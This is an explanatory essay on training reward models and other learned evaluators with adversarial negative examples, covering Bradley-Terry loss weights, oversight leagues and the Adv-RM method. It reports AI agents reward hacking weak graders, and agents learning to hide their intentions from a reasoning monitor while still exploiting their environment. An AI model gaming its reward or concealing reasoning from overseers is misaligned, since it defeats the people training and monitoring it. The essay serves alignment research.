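# Training a reward model on an agent's adversarial negative examples

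## How a learned evaluator is trained, and what a negative example does

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. When developers use one to train a language model, the model in training, called the agent or the policy, writes an answer, the evaluator gives it a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the agent to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known evaluator is the reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons of outputs. Other evaluators include the verifier, which judges whether a solution or proof is correct, and the discriminator, which tells reference examples from the agent's own output.

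An agent that trains against an evaluator tends to find the evaluator's mistakes. Developers can collect the outputs that fooled the evaluator, label them as bad, and train the evaluator on them. These outputs are called adversarial negative examples. Opinions differ on how much they can improve an evaluator. Oversight leagues, in which agents and evaluators improve by competing, are meant to eventually produce an evaluator that is accurate about human values. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) presents a method, Adv-RM, for the smaller task of repairing a reward model's blind spots. Both approaches depend on how a single negative example changes an evaluator, which depends on how the evaluator is trained.

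### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model usually consists of comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method was later adapted for ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score.

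Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers output A to output B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an output's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

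Write Δ for the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one. Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ).

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the preferred output well above the other, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model scores the preferred output far below. Each pair records only which output was preferred, not why or by how much. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss for strong preferences, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

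### The training loop and reward hacking

After fitting the reward model, developers normally freeze it and train the agent against it over many batches of prompts. For each batch, the agent writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. The usual objective is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence between the agent and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the agent's distribution over outputs has drifted, and a larger β penalizes that drift more.

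In 2026 this loop is one part of a longer process. Lambert describes training recipes with many stages, which use reward models fitted to preferences alongside programs that check mathematical answers or run code. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model grade against it. Cost also favors using models, since one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. This trade is worrying for an evaluator because collecting more data averages out noise but does not reduce bias, which is error in the same direction each time.

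Reward hacking means getting a high score from the evaluator without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a stricter working definition, under which the behaviour must raise the proxy reward (the score the agent trains on) while lowering the true reward. To detect this, experimenters need a gold reward, a score that stands in for what people want and is kept from the trained evaluator.

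A fixed evaluator invites reward hacking because its score can be treated as true quality plus an error, and the optimiser is rewarded equally for increasing either. On ordinary outputs the errors are mostly small, because those outputs resemble the training data. But the longer the optimiser searches, the more the top-scoring outputs are ones with a large error in their favour. Bukharin and colleagues attribute the errors to limited coverage, since annotators see only a small sample of what a model might write and the reward model has to extrapolate beyond it. They found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

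An agent can exploit errors in a reward model without intending to cheat. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that when one model supplies another's feedback, exploiting the first model is part of the second's training objective, and that the "adversary" may be just gradient descent. This exploitation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse at the same task on new data. Here, as Lambert stresses, the agent gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score itself is wrong. The KL penalty limits how far the agent can go in search of errors but does not correct them.

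*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured reward hacking with current graders. A 7-billion-parameter agent was trained on medical questions, with the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers. The share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the agent peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When a stronger model graded the training answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The panel's grades are not ground truth, since they also come from models, but the HealthBench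 decline makes it hard to attribute the gap between the training and panel scores to the panel's preferences.

### How hard one pair pulls

If the trouble is that the evaluator stands still while the agent moves, the natural remedy is to keep training the evaluator on what the agent finds. How much a new pair changes the evaluator follows from the slope of the loss. The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so

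dL/dΔ = −σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / σ(Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ)).

Each training step therefore pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ). This factor, the pair's weight, is the probability that the evaluator currently assigns to the ranking that contradicts the label. *APLOT* (2025), which uses a variant of this loss, describes the weight as approaching 1 for badly misranked pairs and 0 for easy ones.

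| Pair | Δ | Loss | Weight 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already ranked correctly | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Hard negative | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| Mislabelled negative | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A hard negative is a bad output that the current evaluator scores highly. In the table its score is 2 points above that of the good output beside it, and it weighs some 49 times as much as the easy pair. This is why adversarial examples are attractive. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 ordinary pairs, all at Δ = 4, and its developers add 1,000 hard negatives at Δ = −2. The additions make up 9% of the data and supply about 83% of the total weight. (The weights apply when training continues from an existing evaluator. In a fresh run every pair starts near Δ = 0 with a weight of about one half, and the difference opens up as the model fits the easy pairs.)

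The last two rows of the table have the same numbers because the loss has no term that distinguishes a mislabelled negative, which is a good output labelled as bad, from a hard negative. If 200 of the 1,000 additions are mislabelled, they have about as much influence on training as the 10,000 ordinary pairs combined.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that swapping the preferred and rejected sides of a pair multiplies its gradient by −e^f, where f is the score gap before the swap. If an agent's output is better than the reference and the evaluator correctly scores it 2 points higher, the correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.119 and slightly reinforces that judgement. Swapping the labels makes the pair push in the opposite direction 7.4 times as hard. At a gap of 4, the factor is 55. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage where the evaluator was most confidently correct, which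 is a drawback for a method that searches for high-scoring outputs to label as bad.

Even a correctly labeled negative example can harm an evaluator. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) studies evaluators that score single steps of reasoning. In this setting, a hard negative shares much of its structure with the correct step, so lowering its score in isolation can suppress the useful patterns they share, and the evaluator may begin to reject good steps. The paper proposes training on the gap between the two steps' scores and moving from easy pairs to harder ones, because badly misranked pairs make early training unstable.

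### Labels by origin: the discriminator

One way of labelling needs no judge at all. Everything from a reference collection counts as positive and everything from the agent counts as negative. An evaluator trained on such labels is a discriminator. The idea is familiar from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which trained a generator of images against a model that tried to tell its products from real data. With equal numbers from each side, the best possible discriminator is

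D(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_agent(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_agent(x) are the probabilities that the reference source and the agent produce the output x. In plain words: of all the copies of x that turn up in training, D is the fraction that came from the reference. If the reference source produces a sentence 3 times in 1,000 and the agent once, the sentence scores 0.75. If the reference source produces it once and the agent 9 times, it scores 0.1, however good the sentence is.

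The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks interprets D, the evaluator's score, as a measure of over- and under-production. D is high for outputs the agent produces too little and low for those it produces too much. When the agent matches the reference exactly, D is one half everywhere and can no longer distinguish their outputs. The tutorial adds that the formula assumes both sources have some chance of producing every output. Training leaves the score undefined for outputs that neither source ever produces.

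*RLVF* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry score that fits pairs in which the preferred output always comes from one policy and the rejected output from another. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probabilities under the two policies, plus a constant for each prompt. Applying σ to log(p_ref/p_agent) gives D, the optimal discriminator's output. A reward model trained only on "reference good, agent bad" pairs is therefore equivalent to a discriminator, and at its optimum its score reflects how likely an output is to have come from the reference rather than the agent. Adding pairs that someone has judged makes the score depend less on the output's source.

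### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can score a bad output high, a false positive, or a good output low, a false negative. These two errors affect training very differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the agent can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cover, researchers planted a flaw that rewarded wrong arithmetic answers containing the trigger "python". The agent's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

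*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classes a low score for a good output as a usually benign error, except when that output was the best one available. Its analysis of a simplified policy shows that an output scored below the agent's starting average will generally not gain probability, which goes to other outputs instead. The error can still reduce performance. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an agent trained with an ordinary rule-based checker finished at 51.8, compared with 54.5 once the researchers had corrected the checker's wrongful rejections.

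It is not fully settled whether false positives or false negatives are worse overall. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) connects false positives more directly to reward hacking, but *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its results do not establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

For anyone who collects training data from the agent, though, a second asymmetry is probably more important. The agent produces more and more of whatever earns an undeserved high score, so a modest sample of its outputs will reveal that error. An undeserved low score stays hidden, because the agent stops producing the outputs that receive it. Labeling the agent's best-scoring outputs as bad can therefore expose false positives, but each mistaken label creates a false negative that later samples won't reveal, because the agent then avoids those outputs.

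A checker's rejections can still be reliable when it misses most wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a language model as a checker of answers to olympiad problems. The model's rejections were nearly always correct, although it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. They could therefore serve as negative examples, but its acceptances were only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

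The label that marks an agent's example as bad might come from a person who read the output, a program that ran it, or a second model that disagrees with the first. It might also rest only on the fact that the agent wrote the example. The loss gives the label the same weight in every case, but the label's source largely determines whether the contest moves the evaluator towards accurate values, fixes a few of its flaws, or teaches it to reject good work.

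## The case that an adversarial agent can drive an evaluator towards human values

The most ambitious claim for adversarial negative examples is that they could teach an evaluator what people value. Paul Bricman made this claim in his proposal for oversight leagues, written in September 2022 at Refine, a research incubator hosted by Conjecture. In these leagues, the agent and the evaluator each learn to exploit the other's weaknesses, and the evaluator gets extra training to stay slightly ahead.

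The proposal responds to the difficulty of writing down human values. If researchers had an exact description of what people want, they could train an AI on it directly. Bricman (2022), in *Interlude*, argues that people may not be skilled enough to write one and might do better to design a process that finds it. Bricman compares the problem to building GPT-3, whose parameters nobody could have picked by hand.

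### Why the evaluator has to keep improving

Bricman starts from five assumptions:

- People will probably build transformative AI before they can state human values exactly, so any evaluator will be an approximation.
- A sufficiently capable agent can game any fixed evaluator. An agent that consistently improves faster than its evaluator will eventually game it too.
- Human overseers can't keep up, because their abilities don't grow at an arbitrary rate.
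- An agent can still learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, within some small range.
- Even a minor lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent could use it to secure a lasting advantage without the evaluator noticing.

By an evaluator's capability, Bricman means its ability to avoid being gamed. Write e(t) for the evaluator's capability at time t and a(t) for the agent's, both on one scale, so that the agent can game the evaluator whenever a(t) is larger. If e stays constant while a keeps rising, the agent eventually gets ahead. If the agent must never get ahead, and the evaluator's lead must stay below some width w for the agent to learn anything, then at every moment

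0 ≤ e(t) − a(t) ≤ w.

Bricman concludes that the evaluator must improve at least as fast as the agent throughout, and that only an automated scheme could manage this. Equal average speed would not be enough. Suppose the evaluator starts 3 points ahead and gains 10 points in one update every ten days, while the agent gains 1 point a day. They improve equally fast on average, but the agent is ahead from day 4 until the update on day 10.

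Bricman would welcome the failure of the first or third assumption, since people could then write down their values or oversee the agent themselves, and nobody would need a league. But if no workable lead exists, the two players can't train each other and the scheme fails.

There is now some evidence that fixed evaluators fall behind. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a generator of answers alongside a verifier. With the verifier frozen, the generator kept improving and the verifier's error rate climbed. When both were updated, the error rate fell and performance was better on all five benchmarks. This supports joint training, but it supports a league less strongly, because the verifier's updates drew on a continuing supply of high-quality positive examples. A league's evaluator would have only the positives it started with.

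Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment, in which an agent learned to exploit a weak grader, with agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of undeserved credit started at about the same level as with the original, smaller agent and rose by about as much. The larger agents don't seem to have been much better at exploiting the grader, although one might expect them to be if gaming depended mainly on general capability. The agent trained with a strong fixed grader was still improving on the outside benchmark when training ended, so if there is a level of capability at which an agent games that grader, the experiment didn't reach it.

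An evaluator can also become useless without the agent gaming it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) considers two outputs with scores r₁ and r₂. Moving a small probability ε from the second output to the first raises the expected score by ε(r₁ − r₂). As the agent improves, its outputs become close in quality. If the evaluator can't distinguish them, r₁ − r₂ is near zero and the agent has almost nothing to learn from. The paper proposes adapting the evaluator to the agent's current outputs before each agent update. Its system does this only in part, because it rewrites the rubrics but freezes the model that grades against them.

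The same arithmetic explains why the evaluator's lead has to stay small. An evaluator that is far ahead may reject everything the agent writes with equal confidence, which again makes the gap zero. Developers of adversarial training already adjust this balance by hand. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that plays chords along with a person. For the first 200 steps, its developers updated the discriminator once for every five agent updates, so that the two would learn at roughly the same speed. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives the discriminator several updates for each agent update. With only one, according to the paper, the discriminator is under-trained and its reward becomes noisy and easier to hack. A workable range seems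 to exist in these systems, but people had to find it by tuning, and a league would need to stay within it as both players became far more capable.

None of these experiments tests whether a brief lead for the agent would be irreversible. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Baker and colleagues that offers some evidence that training can produce concealment. A monitor read the written reasoning of coding agents to detect reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor part of training, agents learned to hide their intentions in that reasoning while still exploiting the environment. Bricman worried about this sort of behaviour, although it falls well short of a permanent advantage.

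### The training signals

A league uses five sources of training, which Bricman calls learning signals. Two train both players, and the other three give the evaluator an advantage over the agent.

| Signal | Player it trains | What that player trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Present exploitation | Both | The opponent's latest version |
| Past exploitation | Both | A mixture of the opponent's earlier versions |
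| Future exploitation | Evaluator | Simulated later versions of the agent |
| Adversarial robustness | Evaluator | Known examples with small changes that cause errors |
| Contrastive dreaming | Evaluator | Inputs changed freely until they score as high as possible |

Present exploitation is the basic contest, in which the agent searches for the evaluator's current blind spots and the evaluator learns to recognise the agent's current tricks. Bricman took the idea from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, whose training included opponents dedicated to finding the main player's weaknesses. The music system trains its discriminator in much the same way, against the current agent's output.

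An evaluator that trains only on the agent's newest tricks may lose its ability to detect old ones, and the agent could then return to them. Past exploitation guards against this by training the evaluator against a mixture of earlier agents, which keeps the old tricks in its data. The agent also trains against earlier evaluators, which pushes it towards blind spots that persist over time. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations* similarly stores positive and negative examples from successive rounds and trains its discriminator on samples from the store, so the discriminator doesn't learn only from the agent's latest output.

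Future exploitation prepares the evaluator for an agent that doesn't exist yet. Let φ be the evaluator's parameters and θ the agent's. Ordinary training changes φ to reduce the evaluator's loss L(φ, θ) against the present agent. Under future exploitation, the trainer first simulates k updates of the agent. The resulting parameters θₖ depend on φ, because the agent learns from the evaluator's scores. In the simplest version, where the evaluator stays fixed during the simulation, the gradient is

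dL/dφ = ∂L/∂φ + (∂L/∂θₖ)(dθₖ/dφ).

The first term improves the evaluator against the agent it would face after k updates. The second accounts for how a change in the evaluator would alter what the agent learns, so the evaluator can avoid changes that the agent would easily counter. Bricman borrowed this approach from unrolled GANs, where it helps balance the generator and discriminator, and thought it was a promising place to look for formal guarantees.

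Future exploitation also means simulating an agent more capable than the present one, which could be dangerous. Bricman suggests running the simulation in isolation and thinks the evaluator would probably flag an agent that tried to corrupt the resulting update. This seems optimistic. Future exploitation is meant to help the evaluator withstand the stronger agent, so the safety of the simulation shouldn't depend on the evaluator already being able to catch that agent.

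Adversarial robustness is an established technique from image classification. The trainer takes an example x with a known label y and looks for a change δ, within a set size limit, that maximizes the evaluator's error. The evaluator then trains on x + δ with the old label. This works for images because the change is too small for a person to see, so the right label stays the same. Some versions also give provable limits on the worst error such a change can cause. The technique is harder to apply to text because even a small edit can change the right label. For example, deleting the word "not" from a medical instruction reverses its meaning.

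Contrastive dreaming, which Bricman believed to be new, removes the limit on the size of the change. The trainer alters an input until the evaluator gives it the best possible score, then adds the result to the training data as a negative example. Bricman illustrates this with DeepDream, a technique that can alter an image to maximize a classifier's "dog" score. The resulting image looks nothing like a real dog, and it shows what the classifier has failed to learn about dogs.

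Contrastive dreaming should work well while the evaluator is poor, because the evaluator's highest-scoring inputs will be mostly nonsense. But a perfect evaluator would give its highest score to the best possible output, and contrastive dreaming would label that as bad too. Mislabelled negatives therefore become more likely as the evaluator improves, and the proposal has no rule for when to stop.

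The evaluator needs these extra signals because present and past exploitation help both players. With those alone, which player was ahead would be down to chance, and Bricman assumes that a single lapse could be fatal. Bricman adds two optional advantages for the evaluator. It could learn to predict which stage of training a past adversarial example came from, which might teach it about its own systematic blind spots. It could also have sole use of transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings.

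All this takes computing power. Bricman acknowledges that the evaluator would be "resource-hungry" but expects little loss of capability overall, since nothing limits the evaluator and each improvement in it gives the agent something new to learn. DynamicRubric, a much simpler scheme, already lengthens training because its rubric writer and grader run one after the other, although its developers report less overhead than with larger reward models. Simulating several future updates of a large agent for each update of the evaluator would presumably add far more computation.

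### The argument from unlimited negatives

The signals are meant to keep the evaluator ahead of the agent. Why this should also bring it closer to human values is a separate question, which Bricman answered in reply to a comment on the proposal. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. People supply a fixed set of positive examples, which show behaviour or outcomes that they want.
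2. The agent trains for high scores, so it produces outputs that the evaluator mistakes for what people want.
3. Each of these outputs becomes a negative example, and the evaluator learns to tell it apart from the positives.
4. The agent then has to find a subtler imitation, so the supply of negatives never runs out and the negatives become more and more informative.
5. Therefore, the evaluator comes closer and closer to what people want.

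Bricman describes the negatives as examples of "inaccurate human preferences", meaning the agent's flawed imitations of what people want, not mistakes by human labellers. The labellers' only part in the contest is to supply the positives.

Suppose people start a league with a thousand good summaries of news articles. The agent might first learn to exploit an evaluator that gives high scores to any fluent paragraph on the right topic. Once such paragraphs become negatives, fluency no longer separates good summaries from bad ones, and the evaluator has to learn to check the facts. The agent may then write summaries in which every sentence is true but the emphasis is misleading. To reject those, the evaluator has to learn something about what readers take away from a summary. People don't have to foresee these failures or pay for new labels.

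An adversarial agent looks for errors where the evaluator's scores are high, which is where errors do the most damage in training. The evaluator only has to be right about the outputs an agent can find, not every possible output. Under the loss function in the previous section, hard negatives also change the evaluator far more than easy examples do.

Let G be the set of all outputs that people would approve of, and let Aₜ be the set that the evaluator accepts after round t. In each round, the agent finds an output in Aₜ that lies outside G, and training removes it from Aₜ. The argument assumes that the evaluator never rejects anything in G and that training eventually removes every output outside G. Under these assumptions, Aₜ shrinks until it equals G.

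Neither condition is guaranteed. There are far too many bad outputs to remove one at a time, so the evaluator has to generalise from each negative, and it may also reject good outputs that resemble the bad one. Only the positives counteract this. They don't protect good outputs that are unlike any of the original positives, and the league never adds new ones.

The second condition fails if there are infinitely many negatives but they cover only some kinds of mistake. Someone trying to work out which numbers are allowed could learn that 11, 12, 13 and so on are all forbidden, and still not know whether 7 is allowed. In the same way, an agent could keep producing new variants of one kind of mistake and never try another.

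The third premise also depends on the agent's outputs actually being bad, though this condition is unstated. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest in which this matters less. A generator tries to corrupt a correct reasoning step so that a reward model still accepts it. The payoffs depend on whether the altered step is actually wrong, so leaving the step correct does not count as fooling the reward model. A league about human values has no ground truth for determining the payoffs.

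Bricman was unsure whether the agent's pressure would force the evaluator "all the way to accurate human preferences". Different evaluators might fit the same examples, and GANs were mixed evidence because their images looked close to real ones but still had visible flaws. The argument gives good reason to expect pressure from an agent to improve an evaluator, but it doesn't establish that the evaluator will arrive at human values.

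### Collusion and shared blind spots

The evaluator's scores are the agent's reward, but Bricman argues that the two players can't both benefit from inflated scores because the league is a zero-sum game. The evaluator's task is to estimate accurately how desirable an output is to people, so inflated scores would count against it.

The music system shows how this can work. Its agent receives an adversarial reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate that the output came from the dataset. Under the usual loss for binary classification, this is also exactly what the discriminator loses on that output. If it raises D from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent's reward and the discriminator's loss both rise from 0.69 to 2.30. The discriminator can't help the agent without hurting itself. (A full league would not be strictly zero-sum, because the evaluator could gain from adversarial robustness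 at no cost to the agent, but the players would still have opposite interests in the agent's outputs.)

The reply is convincing as long as every output from the agent counts as a negative. But under that rule the evaluator also loses when it gives a high score to a good output from the agent. Developers could avoid this by having a person or another system judge each output first. The evaluator would then lose only when the judge caught its mistake, and neither player would be penalised for an error that the judge missed. Counting every output as a negative therefore prevents collusion best, but it also produces the most mislabelled negatives.

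Two models can also settle on the same mistakes without colluding. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and an agent may converge on shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other with no outside reference. They cite URPO, in which one model both answers and judges. Its self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and human preference data remained necessary. URPO has no opposing players, so this result counts less against a league. Wang and colleagues recommend adversarial competition as one way to prevent such a collapse. Their example is APO, which alternates between training a reward model and a language model as opponents, without new human labels at every step.

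### Two systems instead of one

Another commenter asked whether proposals of this kind just replace the problem of aligning one system with that of aligning a system made of two parts. Bricman answered that the agent has to be aligned with the evaluator, which is feasible because the evaluator runs on a computer and can score outputs on demand. The evaluator then has to be aligned with people's true objective through the fixed positives and the growing set of negatives.

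The first half of this answer is reasonable but limited. Bricman claims only "outer" alignment, meaning that the training signal rewards the right thing. An agent can earn high scores throughout training and still behave differently in new situations. The second half moves the original problem from the agent to the evaluator, and its solution depends entirely on the argument from unlimited negatives. Bricman conceded two weeks later that such proposals leave the problem "pushed one step upwards", since people still have to design the process that trains the evaluator.

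Dividing the problem could still help if evaluators are easier to align than agents. An evaluator only has to recognise good outputs, which is often easier than producing them, and Bricman describes the evaluator as short-sighted and not agentic. However, the league requires the evaluator to stay ahead of an agent whose capability has no upper limit, so we can't assume the evaluator will be a small or simple system that people can easily check.

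### Ranking players on one scale

The same commenter gave a counterexample to the assumption that agents and evaluators can be ranked on a single scale of capability. In it, an agent A can game a very strong evaluator E. Almost any agent can game a second, very weak evaluator e, but e rejects everything from an agent whose source code matches A's, so A can game E but not e.

No single scale can describe this. Write c for a player's capability and suppose that an agent games an evaluator exactly when the agent's c is higher. Let B be an ordinary agent that can game e but not E. Then:

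- A games E, so c(A) > c(E).
- B does not game E, so c(E) ≥ c(B).
- B games e, so c(B) > c(e).
- A does not game e, so c(e) ≥ c(A).

Together these give c(A) > c(A), which is impossible.

Bricman accepted that this was probably the most fragile of the assumptions, but wondered whether league training would ever produce an evaluator like e. It probably wouldn't produce one that checks source code. But it's easy to imagine a milder version, in which an evaluator that trains heavily against the latest agent becomes very good at spotting that agent's habits and worse at spotting those of other agents. Past exploitation is meant to prevent this, and AlphaStar used a league because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a single ranking held, an evaluator that withstood the strongest agent would withstand all the weaker ones, and training against past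 versions would be unnecessary.

Current models also show that a lead in one task may not carry over to another. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role in each game. Overseers gained more from general ability than adversaries did in the social deduction game Mafia, but adversaries gained more when the task was to hide or detect malicious behaviour in code. If both players improved equally in general ability, the overseer's chance of winning would therefore rise in Mafia and fall in the code game. These results don't test for circles like the commenter's, because Elo ratings already assume that the players in each game can be ranked on one scale.

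The objection doesn't affect the case against fixed evaluators, which requires only that some agent can game each one. But it undermines the idea of keeping the evaluator ahead of the agent. Without a single scale, e(t) − a(t) is not one number, and the evaluator needs a lead in every kind of exploit the agent might try. Bricman acknowledged that this would be hard to enforce for all of them.

### An evaluator that never consults people

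One commenter doubted that the evaluator would learn about human preferences at all. It might instead select for something easy to measure, such as whatever makes a person press a "Like" button. Preferences are harder to observe, so a system has to infer them from a model of the person, and people would want a say in how that model represents them. The commenter asked how the evaluator would interact with people and learn to understand what they want.

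Bricman conceded that the evaluator has only the initial positives and the agent's negatives to learn from, called this a shortcoming "in most ways", and suggested that the evaluator might also seek new positive examples from people. *Interlude* returns to the problem and observes that, without people, a league can add only negatives. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the original positives are then the only direct evidence of what people want, however long the contest runs.

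*(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* (Bricman, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much the final evaluator depends on those positives. Researchers would draw several random samples from the original set, start a separate league from each and compare the resulting evaluators. Bricman points out that similar evaluators would not necessarily be good ones. But if leaving out a certain kind of example changed the evaluator a lot, researchers would know where they most needed more examples from people.

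## The more modest case that adversarial examples repair a reward model's blind spots

On the more modest view, human comparisons have already taught the reward model most of what it needs, and adversarial examples correct it where those comparisons were too sparse. The goal is only to make the reward model take longer to hack, so developers don't have to show that training it against the agent leads to human values. The lack of new positive examples, a serious gap in the case for oversight leagues, also matters less because the adversarial pairs are a small addition to a much larger set of human judgements.

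Repairing blind spots still requires a way to tell that a high-scoring output is bad. Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 proposal by Amodei and others to search for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. That proposal was never implemented, and paying people to check every candidate would be expensive. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead of annotators.

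### How Adv-RM finds and uses its examples

Adv-RM trains an attacker, an agent whose only job is to produce failures. Two reward models score each of its responses: the target, which the developers want to repair, and a comparison model. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the comparison model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T be the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, meaning responses from the model that the attacker started as. The attacker's reward is

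- r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ is above T;
- r₁ minus a large penalty, otherwise.

The weight λ is included because the plain difference between the scores can be misleading. Scores of 3 and 1 differ by 2, and so do scores of 1 and −1, but in the first case both models rate the response positively and differ only in how much. With λ = 10, the first response gets a reward of 3 − 10 = −7 and the second gets 1 + 10 = 11, so the attacker learns to look for responses that the comparison model scores very low. The experiments used λ values of 8, 10 and 12. The threshold T keeps the attacker from writing text that both models score low.

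The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning and collect the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above T and its disagreement has a z-score above 1.96. The disagreement must therefore be at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each surviving response with an ordinary one that the target scores above average, though below the attacker's. Label the ordinary response as preferred.
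4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

The target ranks each of these pairs in the opposite order from the label. If the label is right, the attacker's response is a hard negative.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the parts of the attack in a synthetic setting, where a large reward model supplied the gold reward. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the response above average while its gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. The rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and zero without the threshold. The attack therefore depends heavily on the unequal weighting, which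 matters later for the kind of labelling mistake the method makes.

### When disagreement means that a response is bad

It isn't obvious that disagreement between two models says anything about quality. Write each score as the response's true quality q plus that model's error, so that r₁ = q + e₁ and r₂ = q + e₂. Then

r₁ − r₂ = e₁ − e₂,

and quality has dropped out. In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between disagreement and gold reward on ordinary responses, which is practically none. On the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70. The target's own scores were similar in the two sets, so they don't explain the difference.

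A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that quality and the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for quality and 0.5 for each error. The best estimate of quality from the two scores, r₁ and r₂, is then (r₁ + r₂)/2.5. If the target's score is fixed at 1, the estimate is 0.88 when the comparison model gives 1.2 and 0.72 when it gives 0.8. The disagreement is 0.2 in both cases, so its size is almost uninformative about quality. If the comparison model gives −3, the estimate falls to −0.8. A large gap below a fixed high score is informative because it means that one model has given the response a very low score.

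Adv-RM uses disagreement to collect examples. Some earlier methods subtracted it from the reward during ordinary training, but Adv-RM doesn't, because that penalty would mostly add noise on ordinary responses.

The key assumption is that the two reward models make independent errors. If both make the same mistake, the comparison score stays high and the attacker gets no reward for finding it.

### How many of the labels are wrong

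No person checks the labels before training, so a good response that passes the filter is mislabelled as a negative. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from attacks on three reward models that were among the leaders when the paper appeared. Four annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models also judged the attacks. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge agreed that the attacker's response was worse.

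| Target reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

These examples are very strong attacks. By comparison, training an agent against the same reward models for too long produced successful examples in only 18% to 24% of cases, as judged by humans. The flaws also differed from model to model. The Skywork model, for instance, gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

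They are less impressive as labels. The success rate was 79%, so 21% of the pairs failed the test, but some of those may have been ties, since annotators could rate two responses as similar in quality. The paper defines success as the attacker's response being strictly worse, so a tie should count as a failure, but it doesn't explain how it handled ties or combined the four annotators' answers. If ties counted as failures, the 21% is some mix of ties and pairs where the attacker's response was better. If ties were left out, the attacker's response was better in all of the 21%. The share of pairs with the preference backwards could therefore be anywhere from zero to 21%.

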